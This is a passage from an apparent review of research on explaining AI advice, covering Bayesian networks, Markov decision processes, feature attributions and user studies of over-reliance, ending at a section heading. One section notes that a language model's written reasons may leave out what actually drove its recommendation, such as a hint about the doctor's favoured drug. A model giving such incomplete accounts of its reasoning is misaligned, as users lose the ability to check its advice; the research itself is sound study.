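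Henrion and Druzdzel wanted explanations that resembled the way people reason, so they asked volunteers to think aloud about problems like Harry's. The volunteers hardly ever used numbers. Some followed the evidence from one event to the next, as in the chain above, but more made up stories that would account for all the evidence. Henrion and Druzdzel built a program that can explain a result by comparing such stories. After the sneeze, it gives a probability of 0.47 to the story in which Harry has a cold and there is no cat, and 0.48 to the story in which he has no cold and a cat has caused an allergy. The program's explanation is that the two are about equally likely because colds and cats are both unlikely to begin with.

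Following the chain shows the direction of each effect but not its size, and Henrion and Druzdzel's version works only for yes-or-no variables in networks with no more than one path between any two of them. The program that tells stories lists only the most probable ones, because the number of possible stories grows exponentially with the number of variables. In medicine, this could leave out an unlikely story that ends in the patient's death, and Henrion and Druzdzel suggest selecting stories by their consequences as well as their probability.

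### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is harder to explain because the advice depends on what may happen many steps later, and the expected total reward can combine millions of possible states. *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) shows how to reduce this calculation to a few statements that still prove the action is best.

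They start with a policy, written *π*, which is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The **occupancy frequency** of a state is the expected number of times the process will visit it, starting from the present state *s*₀ and following the policy. Usually a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1 makes later visits count for less. The frequencies satisfy

*λ*(*s*′) = *δ*(*s*′, *s*₀) + *γ* Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *π*(*s*)) *λ*(*s*)

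where the sum runs over all states *s*. The first part is 1 for the present state and 0 for any other, and counts the visit at the start. The second part adds the arrivals from every state, each weighted by the probability of moving from there to *s*′. Because the process can return to a state, a frequency may be greater than 1.

The value of the policy is then each state's frequency multiplied by the reward *ρ* for being there, added up over all states:

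*V* = Σ *λ*(*s*) *ρ*(*s*, *π*(*s*))

A sum with one term per state would be far too long to show anyone. Khan and colleagues shorten it by grouping all states that earn the same reward for the same thing. Their model for advising students on courses has 117.4 million states, but it gives rewards for only two degree requirements, each of which is either met or not. The whole value is therefore a sum of four terms.

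The program then looks for the smallest set of terms that proves the recommended action best. It assumes the worst about every term it leaves out, by counting it at the minimum reward:

*V*(explanation) = Σ *λᵢrᵢ* over the terms included + Σ *λᵢr*(min) over the terms left out

If this total is still higher than the value of every other action, the explanation is sufficient. It is minimal if no smaller set of terms would be sufficient. The program ranks the terms by how much each would raise the total, then adds them, largest first, until the explanation is sufficient.

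Suppose an MDP for the meningitis patient gives a reward of 100 for recovery, 50 for intact hearing and 20 for leaving hospital within two weeks, with a minimum of 0 for each. Under the recommended treatment, the expected frequencies are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, so the three terms are worth 60, 25 and 10, for a total of 95. The next best treatment is worth 70. Recovery alone guarantees only 60, which is less than 70, but recovery and hearing together guarantee 85. The explanation must include these two terms but can leave out early discharge. If the next best treatment were worth 50, recovery alone would be enough.

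Counting the omitted terms at their minimum matters most when rewards can be negative. Suppose the model also assigns a reward of −100 to kidney damage and 0 to undamaged kidneys, and that under the recommended treatment their frequencies are 0.1 and 0.9. The treatment is now worth 85. An explanation that omitted the kidneys would have to assume that damage is certain and subtract 100. Mentioning that they will probably be undamaged recovers 90, more than any other term, so it comes first even though its reward is 0. To show that the treatment is better than an alternative worth 70, the program must now include undamaged kidneys, recovery and hearing. Together these three terms guarantee 75, after subtracting 10 for the remaining risk of damage.

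The user doesn't see this arithmetic. The program puts each term into a template that gives the outcome, its frequency and, where possible, a comparison with other actions. One explanation for students recommends two computer science courses because they are likely to lead to six completed courses by the final term "about 0.86 times, which is as high as any other action". The other model that Khan and colleagues tested prompts people with dementia through the steps of washing their hands, and its explanations are for their caregivers. One of these recommends doing nothing for now, partly because this is likely to lead to a state without a prompt about 12.71 times. The highest possible frequency in this model is just under 20, given its discount factor of 0.95 and 100 steps, but a caregiver is unlikely to guess that.

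Khan and colleagues generated explanations for many starting states in both models. The table shows how many terms the explanations needed and the average value of the second-best action as a fraction of the best action's value.

| Terms needed | Course advising: cases | Second-best / best | Handwashing: cases | Second-best / best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 0.46 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 48 | 0.81 | 142 | 0.51 |
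| 3 | 0 | – | 94 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 | – | 119 | 0.68 |
| 5 | – | – | 2 | 0.61 |
| 6 | – | – | 25 | 0.69 |

Explanations for course advising never needed more than two of the four terms, and those for handwashing never needed more than six of the 19. Explanations were generally longer when the second-best action was nearly as good, although the two handwashing cases with five terms were exceptions. This is useful because the user can take a long explanation as a sign that the choice was close.

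The proof shows only that the action is best given the model's probabilities and rewards, either of which may be wrong. Users can't check the proof themselves because the templates leave out the rewards and the value of the other actions. However, Khan and colleagues extended the program so that a user who prefers a different action can see the same terms calculated for that action. A student could then see, for instance, that the courses they prefer make graduating on time less likely.

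### Feature attributions and generated reasons

For a model learned from data, the explanation is often a set of feature attribution scores, which the user usually sees as a heatmap or highlighted words. LIME and SHAP are two of the best-known methods for computing these scores from the trained model and a single case. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, using the weights as the scores. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time and scores each by the average change it makes to the prediction across every possible order.

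Suppose a learned model gives *Neisseria* a probability of 0.30 when given neither the stain nor the shape of the organism, 0.50 with only the stain, 0.40 with only the shape, and 0.90 with both. The stain adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its SHAP score is the average, 0.35. The shape adds 0.10 or 0.40, so its score is 0.25. The scores add up to the total increase of 0.60. But a doctor who sees them may think that without the shape the probability would drop by 0.25, to 0.65. It would drop to 0.50, because the model relies on the two findings in combination, which the scores don't show.

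This example assumes that the scores are exact. In practice, attribution methods approximate a complicated model with something simpler, and different methods can disagree about the same prediction, as Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* An explanation's **faithfulness**, which Baer and colleagues call correctness, is how accurately it reflects what drives the model's output. MYCIN's traces were faithful because the program displayed the rules it had just used, but researchers have to test whether an explanation of a learned model is faithful.

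The most common way to test whether an explanation is faithful to the model is to remove or alter the inputs with the highest scores and see whether the prediction changes a lot. But the result depends on what researchers put in place of the missing inputs, and different versions of the test can disagree. Researchers can also create artificial data in which only one known region matters and check whether the explanation highlights it. This assumes that the model has learned to use that region, which even high accuracy does not guarantee.

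The faithfulness of a language model's explanation also depends on whether the model writes its reasons before or after its recommendation. If it recommends an antibiotic and then gives its reasons, the written reasons cannot have influenced the recommendation. If it writes the reasons first, they can influence the recommendation but may leave out another influence, such as a hint in the doctor's question about which drug the doctor favoured. In both cases, the reasons may be medically sound without being what led to the recommendation.

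Changing the input can expose some of these mismatches. If the model recommends treatment for *Neisseria* and cites the gram-negative stain, the doctor can change the stain to gram-positive in the description and ask again. If the advice stays the same, the stain was probably not the reason for it. The doctor can also remove the hint about the favoured drug, and if the advice changes, the stated reasons were incomplete. These checks cover only the changes someone thinks to try.

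A language model is safer when it only puts into words an explanation that another program has computed. Nyberg and colleagues consider this a natural next step for Bayesian networks, but warn that developers would have to check that the text does not misrepresent the network's inferences. Such a check is at least possible, because the network supplies the correct figures for comparison.

A faithful explanation can describe bad reasoning. If a model has learned to recognise the sickest patients by the type of scanner the hospital used, a faithful explanation will highlight the scanner, and a doctor may notice the fault.

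### What people understand

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if people understand it. Nyberg and colleagues tested this with 124 people in the UK, most of whom had little or no experience of Bayesian networks. After a tutorial, the participants answered questions about two small networks, including the one with the sunscreen. One group saw only the networks and their probabilities. The others also saw explanations in words, in colours and animations, or both.

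Every kind of explanation helped with three types of question: how much a finding changes a probability, through which paths it does so, and how one finding alters the effect of another. Average gains ranged from 0.21 to 0.51 marks on one-mark questions. Combining words and visuals worked better than visuals alone for questions about a finding's effect, and there was weaker evidence that it worked better than words alone for questions about paths.

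These are large gains, but the explanations contained the answers. One question asked whether the sunscreen's connection with the beach greatly, moderately or slightly increases the probability of the skin condition, and the verbal explanation included the words "greatly increases". Participants had to find the right sentence or colour and interpret it. Nyberg and colleagues found no benefit from any kind of explanation on questions that required a further inference, such as what would happen to the probability if participants also learned that someone had eaten an ice cream sold mainly at the beach. There were only three such questions, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but a doctor who wants to combine an explanation with private knowledge has to make this kind of inference.

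In *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín recruited 124 people and asked for their opinions instead of testing their understanding. Each participant saw a prediction about a car accident, first without an explanation and then with one. After excluding people who had rushed or done badly on a preliminary quiz, the researchers analysed 88 responses. Most participants agreed that the explanation was clear, helped them understand the prediction and increased their trust.

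Babakov and colleagues' study design cannot establish their conclusion that explanations significantly improved understanding and trust. Participants rated different statements before and after seeing the explanation, so the ratings do not measure a change. The study also had no comparison group that saw no explanation, and no participant had to use the explanation to answer a question about the network.

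The written comments are more informative. In one scenario, the car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical costs were around $10,000. The diagram showed the probability of severe damage rising from 12.8% to 55.3%. The text described one path at a time, and for one of these it said that the evidence "weakly raises" the likelihood of severe damage. Several participants could not reconcile such descriptions with the numbers in the diagram. Both were accurate, because the numbers showed the combined effect of all the evidence. Babakov and colleagues recommend showing how the probabilities change at each step.

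Baer and colleagues studied how faithful an explanation has to be before it helps people predict what a model will do. They generated a series of jagged curves, assigned each to one of two classes, and showed them to 200 people as if an AI had sorted them. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, and a heatmap indicated where to look. Because the researchers had made the curves and classes themselves, they could control exactly how much of the highlighted area was in the right place. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without, and only the second set counted. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

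| Share of the highlighted area in the right place | Average accuracy | Participants who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.690 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 0.625 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.544 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.525 | 2 of 48 |

Heatmaps that were 70% correct were hardly more useful than those that were 55% correct, and people who saw either did little better than guessing. The experiment was inconclusive on whether a drop from 100% to 85% correct does any harm. This matters because Baer and colleagues think real attribution methods may well differ by about that much. Since everyone saw a heatmap, the results also do not show whether a poor explanation is worse than none.

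Perfectly faithful heatmaps helped only some people. In the 100% group, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of their predictions right, while many of the others stayed close to chance. The heatmap showed participants where to look, but they still had to work out that peaks and valleys mattered. Only 12 of the 23 who predicted well could describe the rule correctly. The rest may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the rule, or had trouble putting it into words.

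Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% and 55% groups, where almost nobody could describe the rule, 40% and 37% still agreed.

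## Using an explanation to check the advice

A user who understands an explanation still has to work out whether the advice is right. Across experiments with anaesthetists, neurosurgeons, insolvency specialists and people solving mazes, explanations helped most when users could check them against something they already knew or could see for themselves.

### The INSITE experiment

In the early 1990s, Suermondt and Cooper tested INSITE, their program for explaining Bayesian networks, on six anaesthesia residents (doctors in specialist training) and seven fourth-year medical students. The advice came from ALARM, a network of 37 variables describing the heart and lungs. ALARM calculates the probabilities of several emergencies from the readings that anaesthetists routinely monitor during surgery.

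Everyone worked through the same ten cases, each with a short description of the patient and nine monitor readings. They first listed possible diagnoses and chose what to do next without the computer, then consulted ALARM and answered again. In half the cases they could also ask INSITE to explain ALARM's results. Suermondt and Cooper matched the participants by experience and the cases by difficulty, and randomised the order. The study had 130 subject-cases (one person's answers to one case), half of them with explanations. An anaesthetist who had not worked on either program judged which diagnoses were correct.

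| Subject-cases in which the participant... | Without explanations | With explanations | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| added a new wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 | 0.03 |
| ended with a larger share of wrong diagnoses | 6 | 0 | 0.01 |
| ended with a smaller share of wrong diagnoses | 13 | 16 | – |
| became more confident, in the anaesthetist's judgment | 19 | 31 | below 0.05 |
| rated ALARM's model as too simple | 14 | 24 | 0.10 |
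| rated the presentation as better than "clear" | 0 | 8 | 0.01 |
| rated the advice as better than "somewhat helpful" | 35 | 31 | not significant |

The main benefit was that people with explanations rarely added wrong diagnoses after consulting the computer. Suermondt and Cooper think the explanations made surprising changes in probability understandable, and therefore believable, so people took those changes into account. The anaesthetist judged that confidence rose more often with explanations, but a simpler measure, based on whether the participant chose to keep monitoring, investigate or treat, showed no significant difference.

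The experiment could not show whether explanations help people catch errors, because Suermondt and Cooper chose only cases in which ALARM's most probable diagnosis was correct, to avoid misleading the participants. Anyone who moved closer to ALARM's conclusions therefore improved, and a merely persuasive explanation would have produced the same result. Suermondt and Cooper list the effect of explaining misleading advice as a question for future work.

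The statistics are also weaker than they look. The tests treat the 130 subject-cases as independent, but only 13 people produced them, and someone who tends to add doubtful diagnoses may do so in several cases. The p-value of 0.03 for new wrong diagnoses matches a one-sided test, which counts only differences in favour of explanations. A two-sided test on the same numbers gives about 0.06. Suermondt and Cooper also call the difference in ratings of ALARM's model significant, although its p-value of 0.10 exceeds the usual threshold of 0.05.

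That difference is still interesting because ALARM's model and advice were the same with and without explanations. Suermondt and Cooper suggest that the explanations showed people how many alternatives the network left out. If so, the participants followed the advice more closely while becoming more critical of the model.

### Advice that users can prove wrong

In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the system had to pick one of four exits and got it wrong in a fifth of the mazes. Highlighting its path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes. But when the system gave the same path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", people over-relied about as much as those who saw no explanation. They had to trace the directions through the maze themselves, which made checking much more work.

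In a small follow-up, the highlighting turned blue wherever the path had crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version never followed wrong advice. This shows that people will reject advice they know is wrong, but the design is unrealistic because a system that could detect its own illegal moves would not need to recommend them. In another experiment, people over-relied less when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

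*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation can help a person and a system do better together than either would alone only if it lets the person verify the system's answer. It compares solving a maze to colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no linked points match. Finding a valid colouring can take an extremely long time, but anyone can check one by looking at each link in turn.

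Even a very inaccurate system can be useful if its answers are easy enough to check. Fok and Weld imagine a person who sorts images into 1,000 categories with 80% accuracy and a system that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always tell from the explanation whether the system is right, they can accept its correct answers and work out the rest alone. Their accuracy will then be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82.

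A small change to the question can make the same explanation much less useful. Suppose the system must identify the nearest of three exits, and highlights a path to the one it recommends. The path proves that the exit can be reached, but not that the others are further away. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would not help, but that showing the shortest path to each of the three exits would.

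To support their argument, they classified 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of these, and in all five the person and system together did better than either alone. The pair did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did so when people saw only the system's answer and its confidence.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the results had been published. The five successes came from solving mazes and answering questions, where a path or a passage of text can sometimes show whether an answer is right. Beating both the person and the system is also a demanding standard, and an explanation could prevent some errors without meeting it.

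Fok and Weld accept that checking is a matter of degree, and expect that highlighting 90% of a path through a maze might be enough. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) compared full, partial and no explanations among 474 people, who looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. It concludes that partial explanations can be valuable where reducing over-reliance is critical. *AI Watchdog* (2026), in a review of related research, reports that partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but were less effective than complete solutions. The difference between partial and complete solutions fits the argument about checking, since a complete solution leaves the user less to work out.

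### Brain scans and heatmaps

Medical images are harder to check. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, most of them still in training, to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on up to 25 brain scans each. They had to distinguish glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, from lower grades. For each scan they gave their own answer, answered again after seeing the model's prediction, and gave a final answer after seeing a heatmap of the regions that had most influenced the prediction.

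The surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% after seeing the model's prediction and 88.5% after also seeing the heatmap. The gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant (p = 0.35). The model's accuracy was 88.0%.

Jin and colleagues also counted how often the surgeons and the model were right or wrong. The table regroups the counts for 759 judgments by whether the model's prediction was correct.

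| Number of correct answers from surgeons | Alone | After the prediction | After the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model was wrong (89 judgments) | 50 | 42 | 43 |
| When the model was right (670 judgments) | 576 | 612 | 616 |

Seeing the prediction led surgeons to correct 36 of their mistakes and abandon eight right answers. If the heatmap had helped them recognise wrong predictions, the first row should have risen again in the last column, but it rose by only one.

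Jin and colleagues had chosen their heatmap method from 16 candidates because it reflected the model's workings most faithfully, so an unfaithful explanation is not the most likely reason for the failure. The surgeons said the heatmap showed which areas the model had used, but not what it had detected there or why it mattered. One surgeon wondered whether a highlighted area represented dead tissue in the middle of the tumour, but the heatmap had not highlighted similar tissue elsewhere. The surgeon could not tell whether this was a mistake.

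Fok and Weld say explanations like this rarely expose errors because a system can be wrong for a plausible reason or right for a reason that looks wrong. The surgeons' ratings include an example of each. On a scale from 0 to 10 for how well a heatmap matched their own judgment, they gave one an average of 6.7, but its prediction contradicted the recorded diagnosis (though Jin and colleagues raise a question about that diagnosis). Another heatmap averaged only 3.1, although its prediction was correct. A surgeon who trusted predictions with convincing heatmaps and rejected the rest would have been wrong on both scans.

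The experiment is a weak test of whether heatmaps can help. The model was wrong on only three of the 25 scans, so the evidence about catching errors comes from those three. The surgeons had also answered twice before seeing the heatmap, and may have been reluctant to change their answer again. A separate group that saw the prediction and heatmap together might have responded differently.

By contrast, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports that explanations improved performance. The neurosurgeons' results, which cover one kind of explanation on one difficult task, therefore do not show that experts can never use explanations of images.

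### Explaining the purpose of an action

Users may be able to judge a recommended step in a longer plan if they know what the step is for. Das, Kim and Chernova (2022) tested this in *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* with a computer game in which the player cooks several meals and must deliver each on time. A planning program recommends the next action. A subgoal-based explanation adds which meal the action is for, so "Chop the tomato" becomes "Chop the tomato for the salad meal".

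The 105 participants were divided into seven groups of 15. Three groups received advice from a planner that was right about 85% of the time. One group saw only the recommended action, one also saw the subgoal, and one saw a longer explanation that could list every meal the action might contribute to. Three other groups received the same kinds of advice from a planner that was always right, and the last group received no advice.

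With the unreliable planner, all three groups followed good recommendations about equally often. People who saw subgoals avoided more of the bad ones, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two games they played with advice. The longer explanation did not produce this benefit, perhaps because it listed possible meals without showing which meal the recommendation was for.

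Subgoals were well suited to exposing the errors in this experiment. To create bad advice, Das and colleagues replaced the best action with one needed for a later meal. Chopping a tomato is sensible in a kitchen, but a player who learns that it is for a meal due much later can see from the delivery times on the screen that something else is more urgent. If the planner had instead underestimated how long the salmon takes to cook, it could have named the right meal and still given bad advice. Das and colleagues also warned the players that some suggestions would be poor and asked them to look out for these, which users of a real system may not do.

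The players then played a final game without advice, as if the system had broken down. Those who had seen subgoals from the unreliable planner delivered their meals with significantly less delay than those who had received only its recommendations. Knowing what each action was for seems to have helped them plan for themselves. Each group had only 15 beginners, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

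Researchers have since applied similar ideas to AI systems that write plans and analyse data. *AI Watchdog* cites work in which people were better at verifying and steering a data analysis when the system divided it into subgoals and assumptions that they could edit. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people looked for errors in AI-written plans and drafts, with different prompts to make them think more carefully. The group that focused on assumptions missed errors least often, and the "what if" group missed them most often (p = 0.008). The difference was fairly small, and no other two groups differed significantly on this measure.

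### Explaining the system's weaknesses

A user who cannot check an individual answer may still know that the system is unreliable in similar cases. In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) found that explaining an AI's weaknesses improved the joint performance of the AI and the people using its advice to control a changing process.

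Suppose a program for diagnosing meningitis is right in 80 of 100 cases. It is right in 72 of the 80 patients who have not yet taken antibiotics, but in only 8 of the 20 who have. A doctor who is right 70% of the time in both groups would do better by always following the program than by working alone. But if the program's developers explain that earlier antibiotics make its diagnoses unreliable, the doctor can follow it for the first 80 patients and rely on their own judgment for the other 20. Without verifying any of the program's diagnoses, they will then be right in 72 + 14 = 86 cases.

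The benefit depends on the doctor being better than the program at the cases where the program is weak. If the doctor were also right in only 8 of the 20 difficult cases, knowing about the weakness would not improve the total. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites Rieger and colleagues on this point and suggests that such guidance should be particularly useful when people and the AI are good at different kinds of cases.

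Users can be told about a model's weaknesses only after someone has found them. In a 2025 experiment on predicting people's incomes, researchers trained a decision tree, a simple model made of yes-or-no questions, on another model's mistakes to describe where and why that model might err. Telling people about that model's performance improved their decisions, and explaining its strengths and weaknesses helped them trust it more appropriately. This approach can find only weaknesses that appear in the records used to train the tree.

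### Who reads explanations, and when

An experiment published in 2006 compared how 64 partners and managers (the experts) and 82 less senior professionals (the novices) used the explanations in a working expert system for insolvency. Participants could ask for general explanations while entering information, or for explanations of the recommendation afterwards. The novices made more use of the general explanations and looked up definitions more often, while the experts more often asked about the recommendation and the procedure behind it.

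Access to explanations made people more likely to follow the system's recommendation. The more explanations of the recommendation experts used, the more closely they followed it, perhaps because they had checked the advice and found it sound. But the experts chose how many explanations to read, so those who read more may already have been more willing to accept the advice.

About two-thirds of the neurosurgeons in Jin and colleagues' study wanted an explanation for fewer than 30% of the scans. Five never wanted one, and three wanted one every time. The neurosurgeons asked for explanations more often when the model disagreed with them, as Suermondt and Cooper's account of surprise would predict.

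*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports the same tendency in people without special expertise. Participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with advice from a system that was right in 11 of 15 cases. The explanations were feature attributions. The researchers analysed answers from 283 people, including a comparison group that saw no explanations.

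In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. As an attention check, one explanation included an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those shown it did not follow it. However, this was the easiest case in the set, and the system had agreed with every participant's first answer, so they had little reason to read on. Across all the cases, participants spent roughly half as long on their second decision when the system agreed with them as when it disagreed.

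Participants made the right final decision 75.1% of the time when they took less than two seconds and 66.8% when they took more than 20. They may have spent longer on harder cases, so this does not show that reading explanations made their decisions worse. Overall, their accuracy rose from 65.5% before the advice to 72.3% after it, close to the 73% they would have achieved by always following the system.

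## How explanations lead people to accept wrong advice

An explanation can make someone more willing to follow advice, right or wrong, without making them better at judging it. Suppose a technician misreads the stain, and the program for diagnosing meningitis therefore recommends treatment for *Neisseria*. It explains that the gram-negative cocci and the patient's symptoms both point to that infection. The doctor may well find this more convincing than the recommendation alone. Giving reasons makes the program seem competent, and checking them would mean repeating the stain, which takes much longer than agreeing. The reasons also direct the doctor's attention to whatever supports *Neisseria* and away from signs of a different infection.

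### Acceptance as a goal

Early researchers saw persuasiveness as an advantage because they worried that users would ignore good advice. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) asked 20 practising auditors to evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system that could show its steps, justify its conclusion or describe its overall strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most. Ye and Johnson expected the same result in other fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Users in those fields are also the least likely to notice when a convincing justification supports a wrong answer.

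In *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS*, Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006) studied what makes an explanation persuasive. They gave 116 business students in Turkey 30 charts of stock prices. Each chart came with a forecast for the next week, a range that should contain the price with 95% probability, and an explanation. The students could change the forecast, the range or both. Some students saw explanations about one line long and others saw explanations of four or five lines. The wording was either confident ("definitely") or tentative ("probably").

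| Explanation | Forecasts changed | Ranges changed | Average change in the width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, tentative | 42.0% | 50.7% | 15.9% |
| Short, confident | 42.3% | 57.1% | 16.0% |
| Long, tentative | 44.7% | 56.3% | 16.9% |
| Long, confident | 41.3% | 54.2% | 13.7% |

Students who saw long, confident explanations made the smallest changes to the forecast ranges, but those who saw short, tentative ones changed the ranges least often. The paper's abstract describes the long, confident explanations as more effective for the ranges. The explanations made no significant difference to the forecasts themselves, and Gönül and colleagues conclude that the results support neither of their two hypotheses, that longer explanations are more persuasive and that more confident ones are. They analysed repeated answers from the same people as if they were independent, as was done in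 the INSITE experiment, so even the small differences in the ranges are uncertain.

Whether students found an explanation helpful mattered much more. The 47 students in one class rated every explanation. They changed 27% of the forecasts whose explanations they rated helpful and 55% of those whose explanations they rated misleading. This does not prove that the explanations persuaded them, since a student who already agreed with a forecast may have been more inclined to call its explanation helpful.

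On average, the students found the explanations somewhat helpful, even though the explanations had nothing to do with how the forecasts were made. The forecasts came from a standard formula applied to artificial data. One explanation attributed a rise in the price to a new government subsidy, but there was no company, so the subsidy cannot have existed.

Students' final forecasts had an average error of 16.0% where they had found the explanation helpful and 26.6% where they had found it misleading. Acceptance of advice is a reasonable measure of decision quality only if the advice is better than what the user would have done without it.

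### Right and wrong advice

To find out whether explanations do more than persuade, experimenters have to include wrong advice and count responses to it separately. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, did this with 1,626 people. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, compared with 87% for people judging beer reviews and 85% for people judging book reviews. On the law school questions, the AI scored 65% and people scored 67%. In earlier experiments the AI had often been far more accurate than its users, which left them few errors to catch.

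Everyone the AI helped saw its answer and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the reviews or a short written argument for the law questions. People with the AI's help did better than people or the AI alone, but adding an explanation to the answer and confidence score did not significantly improve their performance. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects largely cancelled out.

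Explanations that highlight text can narrow someone's attention. If a beer review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, an AI that wrongly classifies it as positive will highlight the praise. A participant could easily stop reading there and miss the complaint.

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a trial in *JAMA* in which clinicians diagnosed written cases with AI advice, some of it deliberately biased. The biased advice made their diagnoses less accurate, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce this effect.

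Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested explanations written by GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model. They recruited 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars and asked each to judge whether the prices of 16 cars were reasonable. The model gave advice based on each car's photographs and technical specifications, and was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also saw its explanations.

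| | Without explanations | With explanations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% | 0.007 |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% | 0.515 |

Because the advice was right three-quarters of the time, these rates mean explanations raised accuracy from about 62% to 65%. This gain was significant in Mishra and colleagues' main test, which was one-sided for an improvement (p = 0.025). But participants would have scored 75% by accepting all the advice.

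The table is only weak evidence that explanations help when advice is right and do no harm when it is wrong. Mishra and colleagues found no significant difference between how explanations affected people's acceptance of right advice and of wrong advice. They also had only a third as many decisions about wrong advice as about right advice, so they could have missed a small increase in over-reliance. They conclude that explanations made people follow the AI more often without helping them tell when it was wrong.

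Half the participants also saw two separate assessments, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications. This made them more likely to accept right advice and less likely to override wrong advice, but only when the two assessments agreed. They then overrode 25.0% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% for participants who saw only the overall recommendation.

Participants seem to have treated agreement between the assessments as confirmation of the advice, but the researchers had selected the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Both assessments came from GPT-5.1, so the same error about a car's value could have affected both. When the assessments disagreed, showing them made no difference. Participants could see the conflict, but nobody had told them what it implied about the advice.

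### Explanations from language models

A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, so in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) examined whether more persuasive arguments lead to worse decisions. They asked 320 people to predict either whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. One group saw only the predictions, and the others also saw the model's explanations, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each decision, participants learned the right answer.

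Marusich and colleagues expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more often and become less accurate. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). People followed the AI more often when they saw explanations, but the increase over predictions alone was significant only for the neutral style. They followed it less often when the style was extremely persuasive, perhaps because they distrusted the exaggerated language. This result and the small effects of wording in the forecasting experiment suggest that a forceful tone adds little to the effect of having an explanation.

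People relied more on the AI but were no more accurate, because they also followed more of its wrong predictions. In some groups, reliance on wrong predictions rose more than reliance on right ones. About 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI when they saw only predictions or neutral explanations, compared with 23% for the two persuasive styles. Marusich and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, and the difference in how many people outperformed the AI was not statistically significant.

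Users who can ask questions might be better at finding weak points in an argument. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested this with 306 people who judged ten loan applications. Participants decided alone, saw advice from a system that was right 70% of the time, then decided again.

One group received only the advice. Another could explore five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, including feature attributions and the smallest change to the application that would reverse the prediction. Two groups got the same explanations from a chatbot by choosing questions from a menu, and in one of these groups the chatbot also prompted participants to reconsider their own reasons. The last group could type any question to a chatbot that used GPT-4. The table's third and fourth columns give relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, as defined earlier.

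| Support | Final accuracy | Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | Kept a right answer despite wrong advice | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 minutes |
| Menu chatbot | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 minutes |
| Menu chatbot with prompts | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 minutes |

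Every group that saw explanations was significantly worse at keeping right answers than the group that saw only advice. The GPT-4 group was the worst, although its members spent almost three times as long on the study. They were also significantly worse than the other groups that saw explanations at identifying which details of an application mattered most to the system. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups.

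He and colleagues suspect an **illusion of explanatory depth**, in which people believe they understand something in more detail than they do. A conversation that answers every question smoothly may strengthen that belief. The size of the effect is uncertain because each participant saw only about three wrong recommendations, and the rate at which participants kept right answers includes only the cases where their first answer was right. The researchers also added the GPT-4 group after registering their plans for the other groups.

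### Lay people and physicians

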